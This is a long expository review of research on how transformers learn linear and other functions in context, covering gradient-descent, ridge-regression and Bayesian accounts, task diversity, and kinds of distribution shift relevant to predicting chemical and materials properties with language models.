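Other experiments point to ridge regression and least squares instead. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can either perform a gradient step or update a ridge regression solution with one new example. They then trained transformers on linear functions of eight inputs and compared the models' predictions with those of several methods.

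On data without noise, their best transformer, which had 16 layers, was very close to least squares and much further from nearest neighbour or a single gradient step. It agreed with least squares even with fewer than eight examples, when many different sets of weights fit the data equally well. Suppose the only example has inputs (1, 0) and output 3. This example doesn't constrain the second input's weight. Least squares by convention picks the smallest weights that fit, here 3 and 0, and the transformer behaved in the same way. This is sensible because the transformer was trained on weights centred on zero.

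The algorithm the transformers matched best depended on their number of layers. Transformers with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, the transformers behaved like ridge regression, with a larger penalty for noisier data.

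Two methods can make the same predictions through different calculations, so the paper also examined the transformer's hidden states, training small networks called probes to read quantities from them. The probes could recover the sum of input-output products at around layer 7 and the fitted weights at around layer 12, the same order as in a calculation by hand. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. A probe can show that a quantity is present in a network, but not that the network uses it.

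Whether transformers perform gradient descent in context is still an open question. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a transformer with linear attention mainly learned to compute the slope with a direct formula rather than by gradient descent. Maleki and colleagues call the idea of one gradient step per layer "still-debated". They add that most theories either assume an ideal predictor or choose the weights by hand, without showing that normal training would find them.

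One exception is the proof by Zhang and colleagues that gradual training of a single linear-attention layer, from a suitable random start, finds the layer's best possible weights. The trained layer predicts new linear functions about as well as the best linear predictor, but fails when the distribution of the inputs shifts.

All of these candidate algorithms compute a slope from the examples and can apply it beyond the range of the outputs in the prompt, as the solubility example requires. For scientific prediction, this shared ability matters more than the exact algorithm.

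### Prediction as an average over functions

The other main account describes what a transformer computes but not how. Training with squared error rewards a model for predicting the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability given the prompt. If the model has learned a set of functions, its best prediction comes from Bayesian inference, which averages the functions' predictions, weighted by how well each function fits the examples.

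In Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, the hidden thing to infer is a "concept", such as the structure of a biography, which runs from name to nationality to occupation. Their formula is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The model weights every concept's prediction by that concept's probability given the prompt, then adds up the weighted predictions. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the biography concept fits best, and it predicts "Polish".

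A prompt that lists unrelated people doesn't read like a biography, so it is improbable as ordinary text. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, if each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the improbable transitions between examples. They also assumed that the concept is one of those in the pretraining data. In their experiments on artificial text generated from five concepts, transformers improved with more and longer examples but failed on concepts outside the five.

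For regression the formula is more concrete. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give it for a model that has met M linear functions, all equally often, with weights w₁ to w_M:

prediction = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M) · x_query,

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / [exp(−E₁ / 2σ²) + … + exp(−E_M / 2σ²)].

Eᵢ is the total squared error of function i on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. Functions with smaller errors get larger shares, and noisier data make the shares more equal.

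Suppose a model was trained only on the lines y = x, y = 2x and y = 4x, and the noise variance is 1. The examples are again (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query is 3.

| Function | Squared error on the examples | Share | Its prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | 1 + 4 = 5 | 7.6% | 3 |
| y = 2x | 0 | 92.4% | 6 |
| y = 4x | 4 + 16 = 20 | below 0.01% | 12 |

The weighted average is 5.77, and more examples of the same rule would bring it closer to 6. If y = 2x were missing from the list, y = x would get nearly all the weight and the answer would be 3. More examples would then only increase the model's confidence in that wrong answer.

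A prior can also cover every line. If slopes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the weighted average over all of them has a simple form, which is ridge regression:

w = (sum of xy) / (sum of x² + noise variance) = 10 / (5 + 1) ≈ 1.67.

The prediction is then 5, because the prior pulls the slope towards zero. As the noise vanishes, the prediction rises to 6, the least-squares answer. This explains why the transformers of Akyürek and colleagues made predictions like those of ridge regression on noisy data. They had been trained on freshly drawn functions, for which ridge regression is the Bayesian answer. The two accounts are compatible, because a network could use gradient steps to approximate a Bayesian average.

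### How many functions are enough

The Bayesian account predicts that a model trained on a limited list of functions will average over that list and fail on functions far from it. Raventós and colleagues tested this using noisy linear functions of eight inputs, with up to 16 examples. They varied the number of training functions, then tested the transformers on new functions from the same normal distribution.

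As predicted, a transformer trained on up to about 64 functions did very well on those functions and badly on new ones. With more training functions, its answers moved away from the average over those functions and towards ridge regression, which works for any linear function. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, longer training pushed the transformer towards its training functions and away from ridge regression, while above it, longer training on the same functions made the transformer better at new ones.

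This is surprising because a transformer that averaged over its finite list of functions would have had a lower training error than one using ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer was averaging over an imprecise version of its list, which they modelled by blurring each function into a cloud of similar ones. Even with the best amount of blur, this averaging did worse on new functions than the transformer did. They concluded that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. The transformer behaved as if its prior covered all linear functions, including those absent from pretraining.

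The threshold number of functions grew only in proportion to the number of inputs, from roughly 16,000 for 8 inputs to roughly 65,000 for 32, although the number needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially. More training data could not make up for too few functions. This suggests that a language model's ability to handle a new kind of problem depends on the variety of its pretraining data as well as the amount. However, Raventós and colleagues noted that nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

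*From Approximation to Emergence* takes a similar view of the whole field: in-context learning is algorithmic, but the training distribution shapes the algorithm.

That 2026 text describes research on whether transformers recover the classical method for each function class, such as selecting the few relevant inputs for sparse functions.

### From small transformers to scientific prediction

People who hope to use language models as scientific predictors often draw an argument from this research:

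1. A transformer can learn a fitting procedure that works for functions it never saw.
2. Ordinary pretraining on text instils such a procedure in a language model.
3. Scientific relations lie within what that procedure can fit.

So a language model should be able to predict new scientific quantities from examples.

There is strong evidence that transformers can learn a general fitting procedure, but "functions it never saw" is ambiguous. The new functions in these experiments were mostly fresh draws from the distribution that supplied the training functions. A linear function with new weights is only mildly new, whereas a scientific relation could have a new form. The claim would be in doubt if transformers trained on one class failed on functions of another form, or on the same functions with inputs of a different size. The failure of a single trained layer under shifted inputs is an early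 sign of this problem, although Zhang and colleagues found larger transformers more robust.

Results from the small transformers don't show whether pretraining on text instils such a procedure, because those models were trained on millions of regression problems and received numbers directly as input. Raventós and colleagues note that text collections contain very few passages laid out like a prompt of solved examples. Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models learn in this way, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of the process.

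Some evidence supports the claim. Riechers and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining rewards adaptation to context, and the largest Codex model learned to classify lists of meaningless numbers. The claim would be weaker if language models did much worse than least squares on plain numerical pairs, or did well only when the numbers or names were familiar. The sensitivity to order that Kossen and colleagues found is also a difficulty, because both the weighted average above and least squares ignore order.

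The claim about scientific relations is the hardest to judge in general. Many relations are simple when expressed in the right variables, as solubility is when expressed in terms of the number of carbon atoms. But a prompt may contain only the name "octanol", and the model then has to know that octanol has eight carbon atoms. If the relevant variables are neither in the prompt nor recoverable from it, no fitting procedure will help.

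The number of examples matters too. The small transformers needed about 20 examples for a linear function of 20 inputs, and their error on decision trees was still 0.12 after 100 examples. A project with twenty measurements and dozens of possibly relevant properties could succeed only if the model already tended to ignore most of those properties and the ignored properties did not matter. A relation that a model fails to predict, even with the right variables and enough examples for a standard method to succeed, would be evidence against the claim.

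Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not show that a language model is the better tool. On linear functions, a transformer could at best approach least squares. A language model's advantage would have to come from its prior, as it did for the transformer trained on decision trees, and that prior would have to suit the scientific problem.

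## What "out of distribution" can mean

A case is out of distribution when it comes from a different distribution than some earlier data, so the phrase is incomplete until someone names those data. For a statistical model, they are the examples it was fitted to, but for a language model they could be either its pretraining data or the examples in its prompt.

### Two reference points

Suppose a chemist gives a language model ten alcohols with four to eight carbon atoms and their log solubilities in water, which run from about 0 down to −2.4. If the query is another seven-carbon alcohol, nothing about the task is new. The pretraining text almost certainly contains solubility data, and the query resembles the examples. Small changes make the task new in different ways:

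- The query is decanol, which has ten carbon atoms and a log solubility of about −3.6. It is unlike the examples, but chemistry references cover it.
- The outputs are readings from a new instrument that nobody has published, and the query is another seven-carbon alcohol. The prompt is unlike the pretraining, but the query is like the examples.
- The outputs are the new readings and the query is decanol, which makes the task unlike both.

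A model could recall decanol's solubility, and it could come close on the seven-carbon query by copying the reading of the most similar alcohol. Only predicting decanol's reading on the new instrument requires it to learn an unfamiliar relation and extend it. Lampinen and colleagues also distinguish learning something new in context from applying it to a new kind of input, such as fractions when the examples contained only whole numbers.

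### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking input to output stays the same. Zhang and colleagues use the term only when inputs in test prompts come from a different distribution than those in training prompts. They use "query shift" when the query comes from a different distribution than the examples in the same prompt.

Task shift occurs only if the test functions come from a different distribution than the pretraining functions. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) explains this for linear regression, where a function whose weights are drawn from the pretraining distribution is new but not shifted. The shift can be small or large, and the paper's bound on the extra error includes a term for the distance between the two distributions, which is zero when they are the same.

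Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, produced task shift by limiting the direction of each function's weights, treated as a vector of length one. They trained transformers on functions whose weight vectors lay within a set angle of one fixed direction, and tested them on functions whose vectors pointed elsewhere. For example, with two inputs, a fixed direction of (1, 0) and a limit of 45 degrees, training would include the linear function 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ but not the linear function 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

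In function-class shift, the model is tested on a form of function it did not see in training. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on one class, such as linear functions, and tested them on another, such as weighted sums of squared inputs.

Some papers also use "task shift" for this, which can make a result sound better than it is. Zhang and colleagues include curved and noisy relations under task shift and report that their trained layer tolerates it easily, meaning that its error approaches that of the best linear predictor. But if the true relation is y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly around zero, the best predictor of the form y = wx has w = 0, so it predicts 0 for every input.

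*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) also considers a shift in noise, such as when a laboratory's measurements are noisier than the training data. In its analysis, task and noise shifts do the most damage when there are few examples, as is usual in a laboratory.

In output extrapolation, the correct output lies outside the range of the outputs in the prompt. In *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*, Joe, Song and Chang (2026) use "functional out-of-distribution" to describe a familiar target that has been mathematically transformed into an unfamiliar one. They built 56 such tasks.

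Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, used a transformation that shows the idea well. They rescaled each value y to a number u between 0 and 1 and replaced it with

50 × (sin(4πu) + 1).

For a dataset that runs from −10 to 2, butanol's log solubility of 0 becomes 7, pentanol's value becomes 30, hexanol's 60, heptanol's 87 and octanol's 100. Decanol's becomes 70 because the curve turns down again. The next table shows each kind of shift applied to the chemist's prompt.

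| Shift | What changes | Unlike what | What a successful model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The ten molecules come from a family that hardly appears in print | The pretraining | Apply a familiar rule to unfamiliar molecules |
| Covariate shift in the query alone | The query is a sugar | The examples | Work out how the rule carries over to sugars |
| Task shift | The solvent is unusual, and each carbon atom lowers solubility far more than in any solvent in the pretraining data | The pretraining | Take the slope from the examples |
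| Function-class shift | The property peaks at six carbon atoms, and the model has met only steady trends | The pretraining | Find a form it has not met |
| Output extrapolation | The query is decanol | The examples | Continue the trend past the data |
| Functional OOD | The outputs are the sine values above | The pretraining | Fit the new curve, or identify the transformation and apply it to known solubilities |

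These kinds overlap. Decanol differs from the examples in both size and solubility. After the sine transformation, its value of 70 lies well inside the range of the examples, but its size is as far outside their range as before. Whether a query needs output extrapolation therefore depends on how the chemist expresses the target.

### Hard cases

Whether multiplying a property by −1 creates a new task depends on the model's training. It doesn't for a transformer trained on linear functions with weights centred on zero, since every function was as likely as its negative. It does for one trained only on rising lines. For a language model, the change mostly disguises the original task. The relation between structure and property is unchanged, and the property is exactly as easy to predict with least squares or nearest neighbour. Only recall becomes harder, and in Busch and colleagues' tests the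 strongest models often recalled the original value and converted it.

A standard formula with unusual constants is a mild task shift. A falling object covers a distance of ½gt², and on Earth g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. If the prompt shows 3 metres after one second and 12 after two, g must be 6, and the answer for three seconds is 27 metres. A model that ignored the examples and used the textbook constant would answer 44.1. This is a useful test because researchers can trace some wrong answers to their source.

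New data can reflect a relation that is hardly new, as when a newly measured property closely tracks a known one. Suppose a laboratory invents a test of how readily compounds cross an artificial membrane, and the results follow lipophilicity, a compound's preference for oil over water. Even with none of these results in its pretraining data, a model that estimates lipophilicity well could rank the compounds almost correctly without any examples.

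In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on one molecular property before another. Training on the first property reduced errors on extreme values of the second when the two were strongly correlated, and increased them when the correlation was below 0.35. The first round of training had included all the molecules, so only the property was new.

Removing the column names from a familiar dataset doesn't make it out of distribution. The inputs, the outputs and the relation between them don't change, and the values may still reveal the property. For example, the numbers 78, 100 and 118 beside ethanol, water and acetic acid are recognisable as boiling points in degrees Celsius.

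### Judging novelty when the pretraining data are secret

All these judgements require access to the pretraining data. Developers of commercial models do not publish this data, so outside researchers cannot establish that a task is unlike it and rely on indirect evidence instead.

The simplest way to get out-of-distribution data is to use data published after the model's training cutoff. This rules out recall of the values themselves, provided the cutoff date is accurate, the data had not circulated earlier and the model cannot search the web. However, the model may already have learned the underlying relation from other data. Busch and colleagues asked nine models to predict, without examples, the antiviral potency of compounds from a 2025 dataset that postdated their training. The median correlation with the true values was still 0.37. The same dataset may not be a valid test for later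 models, since their pretraining could include it.

Another option is to invent the function. Wang and colleagues generated random rules that assigned each word one of ten labels, calculated from the numbers a model uses to represent that word. These rules are very unlikely to have been in Llama 3's training data, and the model's accuracy was close to chance. To check whether the task was too hard for any transformer, they trained a small one on it, and it succeeded.

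An invented function can still have a familiar form, like a line with random weights. Tasks with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" can be familiar in the same way, and Wang and colleagues add that a model can label the query correctly by finding a similar example and copying its label.

Blinding hides or disguises parts of the task so that a model cannot use prior knowledge. Busch and colleagues represent molecules as SMILES strings, in which butanol is CCCCO. They combined three descriptions of the task with two versions of the outputs to make six levels of blinding. The outputs were either the original values or those values multiplied by −1 and rescaled to run from 0 to 100. One description names the property, another says only "molecular property", and the third says "sample property" and replaces every character in the strings, so that butanol might become QQQQZ. Each character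 is replaced the same way throughout, so a model can still learn from the strings' structure.

They tried the scheme on 45 boiling points that the models could demonstrably recall. They measured how often the second digit of an answer was right when the first was, which would happen about 10% of the time by chance.

| What the prompt hid | Second digit also right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| The property's name | 83% |
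| The original values | 52% |
| The name and the original values | 27% |
| The name and the original strings | 18% |
| All three | 13% |

Hiding the name had almost no effect, and changing the values stopped only the weaker models. Accuracy under full blinding is therefore good evidence that a model's answers come from the examples. A loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because blinding prevents the model from using legitimate chemical knowledge as well as any memorised values.

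The same digit test can be used to check directly for contamination. A model that has memorised a value should get all its digits right, while a model estimating the value should get the first digit right and guess the rest. Without examples, the nine models got the second digit right 99.9% of the time for atomic weights, 82% for boiling points and 9% for the 2025 antiviral data. For three chemistry datasets public since before 2018, the figures were 11%, 12% and 18%. The 18% was due to values that happened to share second digits.

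The models had probably not memorised those datasets. Busch and colleagues suggest that where a value appears may matter more than its age, since many web pages give boiling points in plain text, while benchmark values circulate as separate data files. However, their test cannot detect approximate memory, or knowledge of how particular groups of atoms affect a property. It can also miss exact recall if the prompt tells the model to average the values of similar molecules, because the average hides a value the model may know.

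### How chemists and materials scientists build test sets

These fields usually define novelty relative to a model's training data, by holding back a chosen kind of case from training. Chemists often group molecules by scaffold, meaning a molecule's ring systems and the chains that connect them, and test a model on scaffolds absent from its training data. *Back to Basics* (2026) trained a language model on molecular tasks, and 55.3% of the scaffolds in its property-prediction test were new to the model.

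Materials scientists hold elements or structures out of the training data. *UniHam* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the quantum-mechanical description of a material's electrons, has progressively harder tests. The easiest removes indium from the training data but keeps its neighbours in the periodic table, including gallium and tin. The hardest removes helium, argon, krypton and xenon, which leaves no chemically similar elements to learn from. In another test, models train on structures of up to 60 atoms and then make predictions for structures of 61 to 444 atoms.

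Other tests hold back a range of values, since searches often aim to find a material better than any known one. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) splits its layered compounds by host structure, by an energy threshold and by both together. Antoniuk and colleagues hold back the molecules with the rarest values of each property and note that this may also leave out particular kinds of structure.

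The held-back values in such a test lie at both ends of the range, so a single R² over all of them can be misleadingly high. Suppose the true values are 0, 1, 9 and 10 and a model predicts 0.5, 0.5, 9.5 and 9.5. Its overall R² is 0.99, but it has only told low values from high ones. Antoniuk and colleagues therefore compute R² separately at each end and average the two, which gives 0 in this example.

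Holding a group out of the training data doesn't necessarily make it hard to predict. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests that each held back an element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry. Models, including simple ones built from decision trees, did well on most of the tests. To see why, they mapped how each model represented the materials and measured how densely the training data surrounded each test case. With magnesium held back, 76% of the test materials lay in regions well covered by the training data, but with oxygen held back, 87% lay outside such regions.

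Li and colleagues call a test set "statistically" out of distribution if any attribute is distributed differently from the training data, and "representationally" so only if its cases lie outside the region the training data cover. Whether cases lie outside that region depends on how the model represents its inputs. A model that receives each element's electronegativity and position in the periodic table can place indium between its neighbours, but a model that receives an arbitrary code for each element cannot relate indium to the others.

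For in-context learning, the closest equivalent of these splits is a query unlike the examples. If a prompt contains ten alcohols and a query molecule whose scaffold is absent from the examples, the query is out of distribution by the chemist's definition, but a general language model has probably read about that scaffold. To make the query new relative to the pretraining as well, an experimenter would have to combine the split with new measurements, an invented target or full blinding.

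## Small transformers tested outside the functions they were trained on

Researchers who train a small transformer on functions they generated know exactly what was in its training data. They can then test it with larger inputs, altered function weights or another type of function, and measure how much each change raises the error.

### Inputs of a different size

In the earlier example, a layer of linear attention with a fixed step size of 0.2 computes the correct slope, 2, from the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), but gets 8 from the doubled examples (2, 4) and (4, 8). The error comes from the larger inputs. Doubling both inputs and outputs makes their products four times as large, and therefore the estimated slope w as well, although the correct slope is still 2. If only the outputs double, to (1, 4) and (2, 8), the layer gets w = 0.2 × (4 + 16) = 4, which is correct.

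Extra gradient steps of the same size increase the error on the doubled examples. Each step multiplies the gap between w and the true slope by 1 − 0.2 × (sum of x²). For the original examples the sum is 5 and the factor is 0, so one step closes the gap. For the doubled examples the sum is 20 and the factor is −3, so w goes from 0 to 8, then −16, then 56. The error on the halved examples is safer because the factor is 0.75, so w rises gradually towards 2, reaching 0.5 after one step and 0.88 after two.

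Zhang and colleagues derived the general rule that a trained layer predicts about c² times the correct answer when the prompts are long and the test inputs are c times as large as the training inputs. Least squares is unaffected by this change in scale, so the layer cannot be running least squares, even if the two make similar predictions on inputs of the size used in training.

An obvious remedy is to vary the size of the inputs during training. Zhang and colleagues tried this and proved that it doesn't work for a single layer, which has only one fixed multiplier, m, for each input. If the inputs in a prompt have variance v, the layer's answer is m × v times the correct one, so it needs m = 1/v, and no single m suits every prompt. The squared error in a prompt grows in proportion to v(mv − 1)², which is smallest on average when

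m = (average of v²) / (average of v³).

The variances came from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, for which the two averages are 2 and 6, so m is 1/3. For a prompt with the average variance, the model therefore predicts a third of the correct answer.

Full transformers do better but have the same weakness. Garg and colleagues scaled either the inputs or the weights of their linear functions by factors the transformer had not seen in training. The table gives the transformer's errors on functions of 20 inputs, given 40 examples, where least squares has no error.

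| Factor | Error with inputs scaled | Error with weights scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.0012 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.0278 |

Doubling the inputs raises the error about 70-fold, while doubling the weights raises it less than threefold, even though both double the outputs. The single layer in the calculation above behaves the same way.

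Zhang and colleagues trained larger transformers on prompts whose inputs had either a fixed or a varying variance. Those trained with a fixed variance handled moderate changes but failed when the variance was four or nine times larger, meaning inputs two or three times as large. Training with varying variance helped at these scales, so the proof about a single layer doesn't carry over to deeper networks. However, the transformers trained this way still did not match least squares at nine times the variance.

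In the same experiments, the error jumped when a test prompt contained more examples than any training prompt, whatever the spread of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is the numerical markers this kind of transformer uses to represent each token's position in the text. Training adjusts a marker only if some prompt is long enough to reach its position, so the later markers keep their random starting values.

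Changing the direction of the inputs did less harm than changing their size. Garg and colleagues gave all the example inputs in a prompt the same pattern of plus and minus signs and gave the query a different one. The error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, against 0.02 and 0.0006 on ordinary prompts. A method that copied the nearest examples would have done much worse. When the query pointed in a direction that none of the examples covered, the transformer answered close to 0, which is the best available guess. It did less well when the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others. It did about as well as least squares for the first ten examples, and then its error stopped falling. Larger transformers were usually more robust to these shifts, even where they were barely better on ordinary prompts.

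Goddard and colleagues report that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) found that transformers failed when the input distribution shifted. They suggest that the training inputs had been too uniform. To test this, they trained on inputs from a limited range of directions. Performance on the remaining directions improved once the training range was wide enough, though the change was much noisier than in their main experiment.

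For a linear relation, the user can avoid the problem of size by rescaling the data to match the training inputs, which requires knowing their scale. Dividing the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8) by 2 gives (1, 2) and (2, 4). The query 3 becomes 1.5, the layer outputs 3, and doubling that gives the correct answer, 6.

### Weights larger than those in training

Garg and colleagues' table suggests that larger weights do little harm, but it only covers increases up to a factor of 3. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) went further in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*. They trained more than 30 models, with up to 18 layers, on single-input functions of the form ax + b. In one set of tests, they drew the training values of a, b and x from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the test values of a and b from wider ones. The table gives the squared errors of a 12-layer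 transformer and two simple baselines. Least squares would be exact in every column.

| Standard deviation of a and b | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Average of the three nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always answering 0 | 2.19 | 19.22 | 52.23 | 199.31 |

At a factor of 3, the transformer's error is under 2% of the error from always answering 0, which agrees with the mild losses Garg and colleagues found at that factor. At a factor of 10, it rises to 37%. Averaging the three nearest examples, which requires no training, does about as well as the transformer at a factor of 3 and far better at larger factors.

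The cause seems to be a ceiling on the outputs. In another set of models, a, b and x were all between −5 and 5 in training, so the largest possible output was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. When the prompt followed the rule 9x, the predictions were roughly right up to about 30 and then stayed near 30, so at x = 4 such a model answers about 30 instead of 36. Further out, the predictions became erratic. Naim and colleagues call these limits boundary values, and found that training on wider ranges raised them but made the models less accurate on small numbers.

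Naim and colleagues separate two meanings of "learning a linear function". The first is achieving low error on functions from the training distribution, which their models did. The second is inferring a and b, and they conclude that none of the models did this. A model that had inferred a = 9 and b = 0 and could apply them to any x would output 36 at x = 4 as easily as 18 at x = 2.

The flat line shows that the models do not apply a general formula. It is weaker evidence about how well they estimate the slope, because a network that estimated the slope correctly but could not output values above 30 would produce the same line. Garg and colleagues' transformer did follow the true line closely for queries of ordinary size.

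Zhang and colleagues had found that a single layer of linear attention works with weights of any size, which seems to contradict Naim and colleagues. That layer's prediction is proportional to the outputs in the prompt, so this calculation puts no upper limit on it. Softmax and the other non-linear parts of an ordinary transformer break the proportionality.

### Weights in directions that training left out

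Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on functions whose weight vectors lay within a set angle of one fixed direction, a region called a cap. Each function had ten inputs, and each prompt held 50 examples. For instance, with two inputs, a fixed direction of (1, 0) and an angle of 120°, the cap includes (−0.5, 0.87) but not (−1, 0), the weights of the function −x₁, so the transformer is never trained on that function.

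They trained 12 transformers, with cap angles from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Below about 120°, a transformer did well on new functions inside its cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, it did equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the centre of the cap. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°.

A 120° cap covers about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions, because most directions are close to a right angle from any given one. The threshold doesn't seem to depend on this share, since it was still around 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75%. It was also the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers. A similar change appeared at about 135° in a task with yes-or-no answers. For small neural networks, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues drew the weights.

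This success means the transformers did not fit their training distribution exactly. The predictor with the lowest possible error on that distribution is the Bayesian average described earlier, which weights each function by its prior probability and its fit to the examples. Functions outside the cap have a prior probability of zero, so they get no weight however many examples the predictor is given.

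If the true function is directly opposite the cap's centre, the closest function in a 120° cap is 60° away. The squared distance between two unit vectors at that angle is 2 − 2 × cos 60° = 1. With inputs of variance 1, that is also the average squared error, the same as from always answering 0. The transformers did far better, so their calculation must differ from the Bayesian one. They behave as if their prior covered every direction, although training did not reward this. Raventós and colleagues found the same kind of departure from the Bayesian calculation when they limited the number of training functions.

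A narrow prior also helped when the prompt was short. Inside their caps, transformers trained on angles up to about 90° beat least squares on short prompts because training had narrowed the range of likely functions. With a cap of 15°, the transformer did worse than least squares on long prompts. The general-purpose transformers performed much like least squares, except that their error never fell to exactly zero once ten examples had determined the answer.

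Transformers do not generalise equally well to every unseen direction. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments by Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) in which transformers failed when the test weights were at right angles to all the training weights. If every training function depends only on x₁, for example, a network can ignore x₂ without increasing its training loss, and it will then fail on a test function that depends only on x₂. A cap wider than 90° avoids this problem because its functions involve every input.

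### The number and the mix of training tasks

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training functions, and Goddard and colleagues varied their range. To see how number and range interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers, four for each combination of 12 cap angles and ten function counts from 4 to 2,048. They counted an error as low if it was under 1% of the largest possible error, and found three regimes.

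| Training functions | New functions inside the cap | Functions opposite the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Few | High error | High error |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Low error | High error |
| Many, from a wide cap | Low error | Low error |

A transformer in the top row has memorised its training functions. Transformers trained on wider caps needed more functions to reach a low error inside the cap, presumably because the same number of functions is spread more thinly over a larger area. Goddard and colleagues' numbers are not directly comparable with the much higher threshold that Raventós and colleagues found with noisier data and shorter prompts.

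More variety in training is not always better. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the error of a simplified linear-attention model when the training weights vary more in some directions than in others and the test weights follow a different pattern. One part of the error depends on how the training variation is spread and on the total amount of test variation, and the other measures the mismatch between the two patterns.

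The simplest version of such a measure divides the test variance in each direction by the training variance and averages the ratios. Suppose the training weights have variances of 1.6 and 0.4 in two directions. For test weights with the same variances, the score is (1.6/1.6 + 0.4/0.4) / 2 = 1. If the test weights vary only in the strong direction, with variances of 2 and 0, the score falls to 0.63. If they vary only in the weak direction, with variances of 0 and 2, the score rises to 2.5. Letey and colleagues' measure also accounts for noise and for the limited numbers of examples and tasks.

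In their model, adding training tasks steadily lowers the error when the test tasks match the strong directions, but can raise it when the match is poor. The measure also predicted the errors of a trained two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention. Across many test patterns, its rank correlation with those errors was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the simple ratio.

The formula implies that training on exactly the distribution of the test tasks is not always best. If there are few distinct tasks, it can help to concentrate training on the strongest directions more heavily than the test distribution does, because the model learns a few directions well instead of many badly. Too much concentration leaves out directions that matter in the test tasks, and the advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

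*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also supports the importance of variety, but defines it by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy. It shows that diverse tasks speed up training, because the network first learns what the tasks share and then quickly picks up their differences. Diverse tasks also allow correct predictions in regions where the training distribution has zero probability.

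*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used sequences of symbols instead of regression. Each training sequence followed one table of probabilities for moving from one symbol to the next, and the number of tables ranged from 8 to 1,024. In all settings and throughout training, the transformers' behaviour stayed close to one of four predictors, two that memorise the training tables and two that work for new ones. The change from memorising to generalising is therefore not limited to linear functions.

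### Functions of another form

The task-shift experiments above all tested transformers on functions of the same form as the training functions, but Wang and colleagues also tested them on functions of other forms. They trained one transformer on linear functions, one on weighted sums of squared inputs, and one on small neural networks, all with 20 inputs, and then tested each transformer on all three classes.

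Each transformer did well on the class of functions it was trained on. On other classes, its error approached that of a model from its training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. The transformer trained on linear functions treated curved data as if they came from a linear function. For sums of squares, as for y = x² earlier, the best linear function is zero everywhere, so more examples cannot make its predictions accurate.

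A peculiar peak in the error supports this reading. The transformers trained on linear functions and on sums of squares did worst on foreign functions when the prompt held exactly 20 examples, as many as there were inputs. Least squares has the same flaw, which statisticians call double descent. Suppose the true rule is x₁² + x₂², and a linear model with two weights sees two examples:

- inputs (1, 1), output 2;
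- inputs (1.1, 1.2), output 2.65.

Only the weights −2.5 and 4.5 fit both examples exactly. For the inputs (1, −1), they give −7, but the correct answer is 2. With the first example alone, least squares gives the smallest weights that fit, 1 and 1, and predicts 0. With many examples, no linear function can fit them all, and the extreme weights average out. The error is largest in between, when the model has just enough weights to fit every example. Garg and colleagues saw the same peak in error when they added noise to the outputs, because a linear function can't represent noise any better than it can represent a curve.

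Wang and colleagues trained transformers on increasing numbers of linear functions, up to a million and far beyond Raventós and colleagues' threshold, but the errors on sums of squares and small networks did not fall.

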